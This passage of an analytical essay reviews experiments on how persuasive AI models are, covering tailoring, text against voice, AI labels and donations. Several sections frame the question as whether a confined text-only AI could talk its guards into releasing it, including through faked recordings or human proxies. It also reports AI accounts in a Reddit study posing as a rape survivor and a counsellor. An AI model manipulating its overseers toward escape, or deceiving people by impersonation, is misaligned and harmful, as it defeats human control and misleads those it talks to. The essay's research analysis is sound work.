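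There is also reason to discount the finding about weak audiences, because a weak model gets some exam questions right by guessing, and it takes little persuasion to talk it out of a guess. If a model knows 40 answers in 100 and guesses the other 60 from four options, it will get about 15 of those right, so more than a quarter of its 55 correct answers are guesses.

Comparing a model with itself avoids much of this problem, because its stored knowledge stays the same. When Zhao and colleagues switched on the audience model's thinking mode, wrong arguments on the exam questions succeeded less often. Their success rate fell by 3.4 points when the persuader kept its reasoning private and by 10.4 points when it shared that reasoning. This matches the prediction that more thought protects against weak arguments. The exam questions couldn't test the other half of the prediction, because the persuader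 always argued for a wrong answer.

The best reason not to apply these results to people comes from the same experiments. The researchers replaced the persuader's reasoning, in messages that included it, with other text, usually of the same length.

| What the message included | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
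| Random fragments of text | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Gibberish worked nearly as well as an argument, and repeating the same thing worked better. Length may well impress people too, and someone who isn't reading closely can use the number of arguments as a cue. But a person who received a page of random characters would assume something had broken.

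Models also differ from people in which arguments persuade them. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) cites a study by Breum and colleagues in which one model tried to persuade another about climate change, and human judges then assessed the arguments. The humans gave more weight to facts than the model did. A model in these experiments also has to read the whole message and answer at once, with no money at stake, no memory of being cheated before, and no one to consult.

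## Whether one system can persuade people who differ

People differ in more than sophistication. The head teacher who wants later lessons might persuade one parent with a graph about teenage sleep but annoy another who distrusts the school. If most arguments work like that, an AI would need a different case for nearly everyone and would fail to persuade people whenever it guessed wrong. In theory, writing to each person privately solves the problem, and an AI that had mastered every human style might manage it in practice. How much this would help depends on how differently people respond to the same message and how much more persuasive a message is when tailored to the person.

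Large differences between people don't guarantee that tailoring will help. Suppose two arguments for a new tram line change three people's opinions by these invented amounts, in points:

| | Argument about cost | Argument about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +12 | +8 |
| Ben | +2 | +1 |
| Chloe | +3 | +9 |

Ana moves much further than Ben, but the argument about cost works better on both, so a persuader facing only those two would gain nothing by tailoring. Tailoring helps when Chloe is included, because the argument about fairness works better on her. Fairness is the best single message for all three and moves them by 6 points on average, while choosing the best message for each person moves them by 7.7.

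### Groups that move together

Alexander Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that unwelcome arguments almost never make people more convinced of what they already thought, although many political scientists have suspected that they do. In randomised experiments in the United States, Democrats and Republicans, young and old, and more and less educated people all tend to move towards the argument they have just read. The shifts are similar and small, around five percentage points for something like a newspaper article, so people who started far apart still disagree afterwards.

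In one experiment, Coppock and two colleagues showed one group an article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator who wanted a flat income tax of 14.5%. A control group read nothing. Both groups then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7.

| Effect of the article | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

All four groups moved toward the senator's view, though the shift among Democratic professionals was small enough to be chance. Among the online workers, the Republicans moved twice as far as the Democrats, a gap that chance would seldom produce, so "parallel" seems a generous word for their responses. Coppock accepts that some groups move more than others. The weaker claim, that information which attracts one group doesn't repel another, matters more to a persuader. None of the book's experiments found a case where it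 did, and neither did Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood when they tested more than fifty factual corrections.

The claim doesn't cover messages about who supports what. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democrats like it less, so the objection that the same words attract one person and repel another is correct here. But a persuader in a private conversation can leave out the Republicans' support, or mention it only to people it will impress.

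Five political scientists discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). Eunji Kim pointed out that most persuasive messages in today's media carry group cues, such as which party supports a policy. John Sides added that on many issues American opinion has split instead of moving in parallel. Andrew Little thought this split was consistent with parallel persuasion, because the parties' supporters may be seeing different information. Sides also asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Jamie Druckman wondered how often anybody still sends the same message to everyone.

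These criticisms limit what the book can explain about American politics, but they offer less reassurance about AI. A chatbot can choose what each person sees and leave party cues out of its message, which is close to the conditions of Coppock's experiments.

### What group averages can hide

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 14 characteristics to divide participants into 49 overlapping groups. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them. The lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points in those 45 groups and from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues. Unless the human persuaders moved a group away from the position they argued for, the AI must have moved each of the 45 groups by at least 3 points.

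The AI's lead was larger among people who started out fairly hostile to the policy (8.7 points) than among those who were fairly favourable (3.7 points), perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. Of the participants who initially opposed the AI's side, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. These figures suggest that the AI's arguments did not repel large numbers of people with different views.

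Group averages can still hide large differences within each group. Suppose a conversation moves both men and women by 10 points on average. Everyone may have moved by 10, or half of each sex may have moved by 25 while the other half moved 5 points in the opposite direction. Comparing men with women can't distinguish these cases if sex is unrelated to which way people move. Testing 14 characteristics makes it less likely that an important difference was missed, but people may differ in ways no survey asked about, such as whether a former boss used to argue the same way.

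Nobody can measure one person's effect directly, because the same person can't both have the conversation and not have it. Researchers can look at how spread out the answers are. If *Y* is the answer someone would give without the conversation and *e* is its effect on them, the spread of answers afterwards is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y+e)=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\operatorname{Var}(e)+2\operatorname{Cov}(Y,e).$$

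If answers in the control group have a standard deviation of 20 points and persuasion moves everyone equally, the persuaded group's standard deviation will also be 20. If the effects instead vary between people with a standard deviation of 10, and are unrelated to where people started, it should be about 22.4. But opponents tend to move further, which pulls answers together and can cancel the extra spread.

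An average effect across everyone can hide differences between groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but had different effects on particular groups. This result doesn't contradict Coppock, whose claim is about opinions on policy rather than turnout.

### Fitting the message to data about a person

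A persuader can tailor a message using facts gathered beforehand, such as someone's age, party or personality. There was little evidence on how well language models do this before the recent experiments. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly tested it. Four of the best-known experiments on tailoring seem to disagree.

Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) used video advertisements instead of a language model. According to MIT News' *Study*, they showed many ads to more than 23,000 Americans and trained a statistical model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 other people either the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall, or a random ad.

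In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write a 200-word message for each reader on one of four American political issues. Some messages used up to nine facts about the reader, some used incorrect ones, and some used none.

In some of the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 was given its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political party. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring a model's messages to the person. They told the model how the person had rated the issue and why, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and used such details to choose between draft replies.

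| Experiment | Gain from personal data |
|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | 70% more effective than the best single ad, in one of two kinds of campaign |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 4.8 points, against 6.2 for an untailored message |
| GPT-4 debates | 49% higher odds of agreement, with a margin of error from −3% to +128% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 0.4 points, and never more than 1 |

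In the debates, GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of winning agreement than a human opponent without it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this 81% as the gain from having the data, which is probably a common mistake. The gain should be measured against GPT-4 without the data, whose odds were 22% higher than a human's, so it is 1.81/1.22, or about 49%. The original article called this gain statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the gain narrowly misses significance (the probability of so large a difference by chance is 7%, not 4%). Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the same data.

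Tappin and colleagues, who got the largest clear gain, had seen how thousands of people reacted, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from a list of traits. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may misjudge what particular groups think, or may stereotype them, so that a message written for a 60-year-old churchgoing Democrat puts off most people who fit that description. They also suggest the most persuasive case for a policy may be the same for everyone. People seem to guess badly too. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaign staff can't discount their own reactions when they judge how an ad will affect people unlike themselves.

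The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on what the tailored message is compared with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to wrong facts about the reader moved people by 3.1 points. Correctly tailored messages did 1.7 points better than those but 1.4 points worse than an untailored message, though either difference could be chance. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found something similar for charity appeals. Wrongly tailored appeals did worst in both of its studies, while correctly tailored ones beat generic ones in only one. Tailoring a message to wrong facts about someone can therefore weaken it more than correct tailoring strengthens it.

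One of the more enthusiastic findings comes from *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which compared ads that matched people's personalities with ads that matched them less well. It estimated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would win over about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But people in that study rated how persuasive the ads were, which is different from being persuaded. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore distinguishes how people rate a message from whether it changes what they think or do. It cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional tone or apparent personality altered people's trust in it without consistently altering what they gave to charity.

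The gain from tailoring may be small but hard to remove. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people ads tailored to their personality along with a pop-up warning, and the ads kept their advantage. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) deny having shown that tailoring fails, since they tested only one model with one set of instructions. They expect better systems to do better.

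The 2025 experiments leave less room for that hope, at least in conversations about policy. A gain of 0.4 points is about a twentieth of the effect of an ordinary persuasive chat. One reason may be that a long chat already contains something for most people. Suppose, for illustration, that any given claim appeals to a random tenth of the audience. Three claims leave 73% of people without one that appeals to them, but 37, the number the AI made in a typical full-speed conversation in 2026, leave only

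$$0.9^{37}\approx 2\%.$$

Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why messages with more claims are more persuasive. If this explanation is right, the AI can persuade different people by making so many arguments that it hardly needs to match them to each person. A ten-word message has no room for that, so choosing the right argument matters much more.

### Adapting to what the person says

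The other reason is that even an AI that starts with no information about someone learns about them by talking to them. Within a few messages, a person who objects to a higher pension age may have mentioned their bad back and their distrust of the Treasury. Knowing in advance that they are 58 and vote Labour adds little to that. All the models in the 2025 experiments could see people's replies, so the 0.4 points measure how much personal data adds to adapting during the conversation, not the total effect of tailoring.

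Conspiracy theories are a good test of adaptation, because two people who both think the moon landings were faked may have entirely different reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 American believers to describe a theory in their own words and give the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Argument can therefore weaken such beliefs, though someone whose belief falls by a fifth may still be a fairly firm believer.

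Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) later got a similar result when they told people they were talking to a human expert, so the method doesn't depend on people trusting a machine's neutrality. The claims don't have to be true either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Costello's group, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of adapting to each person. The believers received facts as well as individual attention, and a good leaflet about the moon landings might have produced part of the effect. In the 2025 experiments, the conversations that beat a 200-word message were longer as well as interactive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for interaction or tailoring over a single generic message. All of them moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.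 *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that fitting a reply to its context can make it more persuasive.

To separate the effect of adaptation from that of the information itself, researchers could show some people the AI's side of a conversation with somebody else. These people would read as many words and facts as those who had the conversation, but the answers would address another person's objections. If their views changed nearly as much, adaptation would add very little to the AI's persuasiveness.

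### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailored arguments on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts to comment on 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version was trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a successful member of the forum.

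| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% |
| AI trained on the forum's style | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

Personal data added 1.2 points, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this was a real gain. Excluding posts that users later deleted left 478, or about 160 for each version, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The version written in the community's own style did worse, which is more surprising because people who doubt that one system can persuade everyone often point to differences in style. However, that version also used a different model, so style may not explain the result.

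Even the generic AI could tailor its replies, because each poster had spent several paragraphs explaining what they thought and why. Unlike most commenters, it also had software that drafted 16 replies to each post and another model that picked the best one in a knockout tournament. The human figure includes every careless comment, so comparing the AI with individual users is fairer, and the generic AI still ranked above 96% of the forum's most successful regular commenters. However, all the posters had asked strangers to change their minds, and they may sometimes have awarded a delta out of courtesy.

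The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher read each comment before it was posted. But the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users hadn't agreed to take part or to let software guess their ethnicity and politics. Some accounts had posed as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. They also complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers said they wouldn't publish the results.

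The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. Users may have awarded some of the deltas for an invented survivor's experience instead of an argument, which would make those comments manipulation under any definition used here. The false identities point to a kind of tailoring that the other experiments didn't test, since an AI writing text can change who seems to be speaking as easily as what they say.

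### Other countries

Nearly all these experiments used American or British participants. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots that argued for candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

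The effect had the same direction in all three countries, as Coppock would expect, but its size differed. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little new. Three elections are too few to tell how much of the difference comes from the candidates and how much from the country.

Akbulut and colleagues' 2026 study of harmful manipulation covered about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The results differed significantly between the countries, and the researchers warn that findings from one region may not apply in another. These comparisons probably understate how much people vary, because someone in Pune who fills in online surveys for money may have more in common with a survey-taker in Leeds than with a farmer fifty miles away. A model is also likely to argue less well in a language with little written text for it to learn from.

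### Whether a hundred profiles are enough

According to the source of the five-level scale of persuasion described earlier, people probably don't differ enough for true individual tailoring to matter. Advertisers and religions already divide their audiences into groups, and on this view about 100 profiles would capture most of the benefit of tailoring. If so, a superintelligence that understood each person perfectly would have little advantage over a competent marketing department.

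Tappin and colleagues' results support this. Choosing ads by a single characteristic worked as well as using up to four, so a handful of profiles was enough. Even with few profiles, it can take many facts about each person to work out which one they belong to. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how well different messages would persuade people to choose efficient light bulbs, and choosing the message by twenty facts about each person saved roughly four times as much energy as choosing it by ten. But a campaign with six messages would still need only six profiles, one for the people who respond best to each message.

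A language model can write an unlimited number of messages, so the question becomes how many independent traits affect what persuades someone. Suppose people are spread evenly along each trait, all traits matter equally, and the loss from a badly fitted message grows with the square of the mismatch. With two traits, a grid of ten by ten gives 100 profiles and removes 99% of the loss. With twenty traits, 100 profiles are only enough to cut six of them in half, since 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128. Halving a trait removes three-quarters of its share of the loss, so in total the grid removes

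$$\frac{6}{20}\times\frac34=22.5\%.$$

Better groupings would do somewhat better, but the claim would still fail if twenty traits really mattered. They don't seem to matter for short policy arguments. Personal data adds less than a point in total there, so it makes little difference whether 100 profiles capture half of that gain or all of it.

The claim is weakest when someone's reasons are unique to them. No list of 100 profiles would include a man who believes the moon landings were faked because of a photograph his uncle showed him in 1987. An AI doesn't need such a list, because it can ask him why he believes it. A person's replies may be more useful than any profile for anything more personal than politics, such as getting a particular guard to break a rule, but none of these experiments tested that.

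## What is lost when the persuader has no body, face or voice

Even well-chosen words can fail if they come from the wrong source. "Put your phone away" works better from a police officer at the car window than from a ten-year-old in the back seat, and probably better from either than from an app. People who doubt the power of text think that much of what looks like skill with words depends on the speaker's identity and physical presence.

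In a forum discussion of AI persuasion, one participant cited Charles Manson, who controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and Daryl Davis, a black musician who got members of the Ku Klux Klan to quit. Neither relied mainly on argument. Davis befriended Klansmen in person, and it is presumably hard to keep thinking someone is inferior after years of sharing meals with them. An AI limited to text could write everything Davis said, but it couldn't spend time with people in person as he did.

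According to the piece that introduced the five-level scale of persuasion, people often do what others want because they get something in return. A car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, an employer money and status, and a stranger in a bar romance. Refusing a person also has consequences. Someone might send their mother flowers on Mother's Day partly because she would be sad at the next visit if they didn't, but they can close the laptop if a chatbot starts to nag.

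The same author compares a text-only superintelligence to a superhuman chess program that has only half its pieces and so loses to a mediocre player. But the outcome depends on which pieces are missing, since programs trained to play without their queen regularly beat strong amateurs. Some of the losses on the author's list also have little to do with being limited to text. An AI with a bank account can pay people by typing, and it can do them favours by giving good advice.

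### Marks that give an imitation away

An AI without a body might pretend to be a person, such as a colleague who is travelling. The scale's author doubts that this would work well, because imitations tend to differ from the original in detectable ways. Making something that does the same job as another thing is fairly easy, but making a copy that nobody can tell from the original is much harder. Play money works in a board game because the game needs only a few of money's properties. A real banknote has many more, such as the feel of the paper, and a forger has to copy every one that somebody might check, without knowing which ones those will be.

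Suppose, with invented numbers, that each detail someone checks has a 2% chance of exposing an imitation. After *k* independent checks, the chance that it survives is

$$0.98^k,$$

which is 82% for ten checks and 13% for a hundred.

Text helps an imitator because it gives the reader less to check. A reader can't examine a voice or a handshake, so the argument is stronger against robots and faked video calls than against typed messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 39% of people shown AI-written arguments without a named author thought a human had written them, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Impersonating a particular person is harder. An AI posing as the reader's sister may not know what the family called the dog, and a suspicious reader can phone the real sister.

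Someone guarding a confined AI already knows it is an AI, so there is no imitation to expose. The author replies that this knowledge protects the guard. Early cinema audiences supposedly ducked when a train came towards the screen, but better films never sent people running for the exits, because they knew they were at the cinema. That is true, but people still cry at films they know are fiction.

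### Asking for a favour

The clearest evidence that presence matters comes from small requests. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a 44-question personality survey without pay. Some students asked in person on campus and others by email, in nearly the same words. About 186 of the 260 people asked in person agreed, compared with about 4 of the 190 asked by email. The students had expected about half of the strangers to agree either way.

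Much of that gap may be due to attention, since an email is easier to miss than a student holding a stack of forms. In a second experiment, the researchers looked only at people who had already agreed to answer a questionnaire for $1, and asked them to proofread a document unpaid. In person, 78% agreed, compared with 35% by email. The email figure is based on only 44 of the 210 people who received the message, and those 44 may be unusually willing to answer emails. Even so, this twofold difference is probably a better guide than the 34-fold one to how a guard who has to read an AI's messages would respond.

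The usual explanation is that refusing someone to their face is awkward. People in the second experiment said that refusing would be only slightly more uncomfortable in person than in writing (3.4 against 3.0 on the researchers' scale). Their trust in the person asking differed more (5.7 in person against 4.4 in writing). Strangers apparently seem more harmless in person. But these are people's own accounts, and they may not notice or admit that they said yes to avoid an awkward moment.

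A voice seems to recover part of what email loses. According to a Toronto Metropolitan University summary of later experiments by the same two researchers (Catt, 2021, *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom*), asking in person worked better than any other channel, and richer channels worked better than email. The researchers advise using video or the phone when a meeting is impossible.

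Based on the figures from the first experiment, an AI would have to send about 34 emails to match one request made in person. An AI could do that far more easily than a student could. Being unable to ask in person matters much more if the AI needs one particular person to agree.

### Changing an opinion

Text seems to lose less when the aim is to change an opinion. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 48 political advertisements and 24 widely viewed clips about Covid-19 on 7,609 Americans. For each clip assigned to a participant, the researchers randomly chose whether that person would watch it, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or receive nothing.

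| Difference, in standard deviations | Political ads | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video over transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message: video over transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message: transcript over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, video would have raised agreement by only 2 or 3 points more than the transcript did. But the transcript raised it by only 2 to 4 points, so adding pictures and sound roughly doubled a small effect. The comparison probably overstates video's advantage, because the transcript included notes on what the camera showed, and few people would write a pamphlet that way.

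Video was considerably better than text at convincing people that an event had really happened. This could matter to an AI trying to deceive someone. A guard who doubts a typed claim that the director has approved the AI's release may find a recording of the director saying so more convincing.

Writing can be more persuasive than speech or video when the material is difficult. In *Communication Modality as a Determinant of Message Persuasiveness and Message Comprehensibility*, the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly (1976) gave students an easy or a difficult version of a message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The easy version persuaded best on video and worst in writing, but the difficult version persuaded best in writing. Students also understood the difficult version better in writing, presumably because they could reread it. In a 1983 study, they found that likeable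 speakers were more persuasive on tape and unlikeable ones in writing. Text might therefore be the more persuasive medium for an AI with a complicated case and a bad reputation.

Deep canvassing, the sympathetic style of conversation that gave chatbots no advantage, seems to depend on human contact. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2020) describes three field experiments with it on attitudes to transgender people and to immigrants without legal status. On the doorstep, arguments alone had no detectable effect, but similar conversations that included a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories reduced prejudice for at least four months. The method also worked by phone, though apparently less well. The researchers didn't randomly assign voters to a visit or a call, so this comparison is rough.

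Being on the doorstep was evidently not enough by itself, since the canvassers who only argued were there too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study of video conversations in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not increase persuasion. In their own typed contests, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71% of conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Stories may persuade only when they are spoken aloud, or when the listener believes the teller. An AI has no life of its own to draw on, so any personal story it tells is made up.

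Studies of requests and studies of opinions probably get different results because people answer a request on the spot. Someone who agrees to fill in a form decides while the student is still there, so the social pressure has to last only half a minute. People in experiments on opinion answer a questionnaire, usually in private, and disappoint nobody if they haven't changed their minds. A stranger's request also contains little evidence, so the response depends heavily on how the stranger seems. An argument includes evidence, which is much the same when typed.

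Letting a confined AI out is more like granting a request than like changing one's mind about the minimum wage. The AI could spend weeks arguing that its release would be right, but the guard would still have to release it. The experiments on opinion may therefore understate how much an AI would lose by having only text.

### How text can bring people closer

Some features of text favour the persuader. Walther (1996), in *Computer-Mediated Communication*, called some online relationships "hyperpersonal", meaning closer than they would have been if the people had met. Penfriends who fall in love before they meet are an example. In the theory, which AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal Model* summarises, writers show only their best side and have time to compose. Readers have few cues, so they fill the gaps with flattering guesses. Each side then responds to the other's guesses, which encourages both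 to live up to them.

In Walther's experiments, groups working online got to know one another more slowly than groups that met in person, but their relationships eventually became more intimate.

Most of the theory applies to a language model. It can revise every message before sending it, and it has no face to contradict what the reader imagines. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, using text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. People who typed disclosed more about themselves, and their conversations had more emotional content. The researchers suggest that typing is more private than speaking, and that people can imagine whatever voice and personality suit them.

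After adjusting for time spent, the people who typed were also slightly more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But people spent longer with the voices, about six minutes a day with the expressive one and four with text. The instructions for the voices changed what the chatbot said, so the differences may not come from sound alone. The study didn't measure persuasion, though someone who reveals more about themselves gives a persuader more to use.

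Walther's readers fill gaps in what they know about a writer with flattering guesses, but the strangers in the email experiment seem to have filled them with suspicion. This is probably because readers' expectations differ. Someone looking for company may guess kindly, while someone who gets an unexpected request has reason to be wary. If so, hyperpersonal closeness is a greater risk with companions and assistants that people choose to use than with a confined AI, whose guards should be wary from the start. Lonely guards on long shifts might be an exception.

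### Knowing that it is a machine

If people discount what machines tell them, labeling a message as AI-written should make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans, using messages GPT-4o wrote about four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the message came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The study had no control group without a message, so some of this rise may have had other causes.

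Support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Nearly everyone believed what they had been told about the author. When the researchers excluded those who didn't, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label may therefore make text slightly less persuasive, at least for some audiences.

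Some other studies find a clearer penalty for AI labels, but often in how people rate a message or its author. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, describes experiments in which people found arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, and disliked vaccine messages credited to an AI instead of a health authority. In another experiment, people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. A label may therefore change people's opinion of the author but not of the policy.

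The messages Gallegos and colleagues used were also full of evidence, which readers can assess no matter who wrote it. The researchers expect an AI label to reduce persuasion more when a message makes a personal, human-sounding appeal. For example, the label would weaken a chatbot's message written "as a mother of three" more than one that quotes unemployment figures.

Ratings of how human the persuader seemed point the same way. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI and shortened its messages, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Seeming human was clearly not the main source of its power. It may still have helped a little. If each extra point of human-likeness added *h* points of persuasion, the lost speed and content must have cost

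$$4.2+7.5h$$

points. With *h* at 0.2, for example, that would be 5.7 points. The experiment can't tell us what *h* is, because everything changed at once.

The result also means that an AI would be less persuasive if it had to pass for a person. An AI that replies with 300 words in under a second is easy to suspect, so it would have to write at a person's pace. In this experiment, slowing to that pace erased the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters.

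### Adding a voice and a face

Few experiments have compared text with other ways of presenting the same AI. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups spoke about sustainability with an animated figure: a beluga whale, an ordinary woman, or a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg or the actor Emma Watson. The fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and afterwards, people made hypothetical choices between versions of four products with more or less packaging.

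People who spoke to a figure chose 0.4 to 0.6 more of the four low-packaging products than those who had no conversation. The text chatbot made no difference. People who spoke to the ordinary woman, the closest match to the chatbot, chose 0.4 more of the products than those who used the chatbot. But she was not clearly better than the chatbot at changing general attitudes to the environment, and none of the figures made people more willing to donate part of a bonus or share information about the climate.

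The design may have prevented the chatbot from using text's main strength, which is delivering a lot of evidence at once. All the conversations used short turns, and apart from one comparison of packaging, the AI gave figures only when people asked for them. The text chatbot was a little like Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed AI. A chatbot that could send 300 words of evidence at a time might have done better.

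About two months later, half the participants returned. Only those who had talked to the whale still chose clearly more low-packaging products than the group without a conversation, and some of them had talked to it again in the meantime. Nobody tested a text-only whale, so it is unclear whether the effect depended on seeing and hearing it.

Other comparisons are too small to be conclusive. In *Future You* (2025), people talked to an AI version of their future selves through text, voice or an avatar, and the formats didn't differ significantly in persuasion, trust or engagement. With fewer than 100 people across four groups, the study could have detected only a large difference. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that an AI changed opinions in both text and audio, but its audio group had 24 people, who could also read a transcript.

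Spoken AI can change people's opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), British participants discussed feminism aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views. The AI shifted opinions towards whichever side the researchers had assigned it, though more strongly when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. It nearly always flattered or accommodated people, which affected how they experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. The study did not include a text version for comparison.

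Voice might also help human persuaders more than it helps AI. The elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at roughly 150. A debater could therefore say about four times as much per minute aloud, while the AI could talk no faster than people can follow. If the AI leads in text because it delivers more words per minute, its lead should shrink in conversation, even if it has a perfect voice. This is still a prediction, because nobody has repeated the contest aloud with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which people judged someone they disagreed with to be more thoughtful when they heard that person speak than when they read that person's words.

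### Text as a chosen restriction

Existing AI systems are not limited to text. Frantzi and colleagues note that OpenAI has given ordinary users access to GPT-Live, a voice system that can listen and speak at the same time. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn built their talking whale with commercially available tools. An AI can also pay or persuade someone to meet people in its place, and that person can show their face, shake hands and perhaps wear a uniform.

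The question of what an AI could do with text alone is therefore partly artificial. The restriction isolates the power of words from everything else a persuader might use, but it would apply to a real AI only if somebody enforced it. A laboratory that allowed its AI only typed messages would also have to make sure that nobody who read them made phone calls or visited people on its behalf.

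## From changed opinions to acts against a person's interests

Someone who moves from 40 to 50 on a survey scale about the pension age has given nothing up. They may have learned a true fact, so the shift doesn't show that anyone deceived them or exploited a weakness. They may also go on voting and spending as before. Experiments that measure what people do are more informative, but ethical limits keep the stakes small. Cases of fraud and mental illness involve serious harm, but its cause is much harder to identify.

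### Donations and petitions

In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The conversations were typed and usually took about ten minutes. Afterwards, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

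About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead was 1.4 points, with a margin of error from −2.2 to +5.0. So there is no sign that the AI made people lasting donors, but the charity kept the money from the first round.

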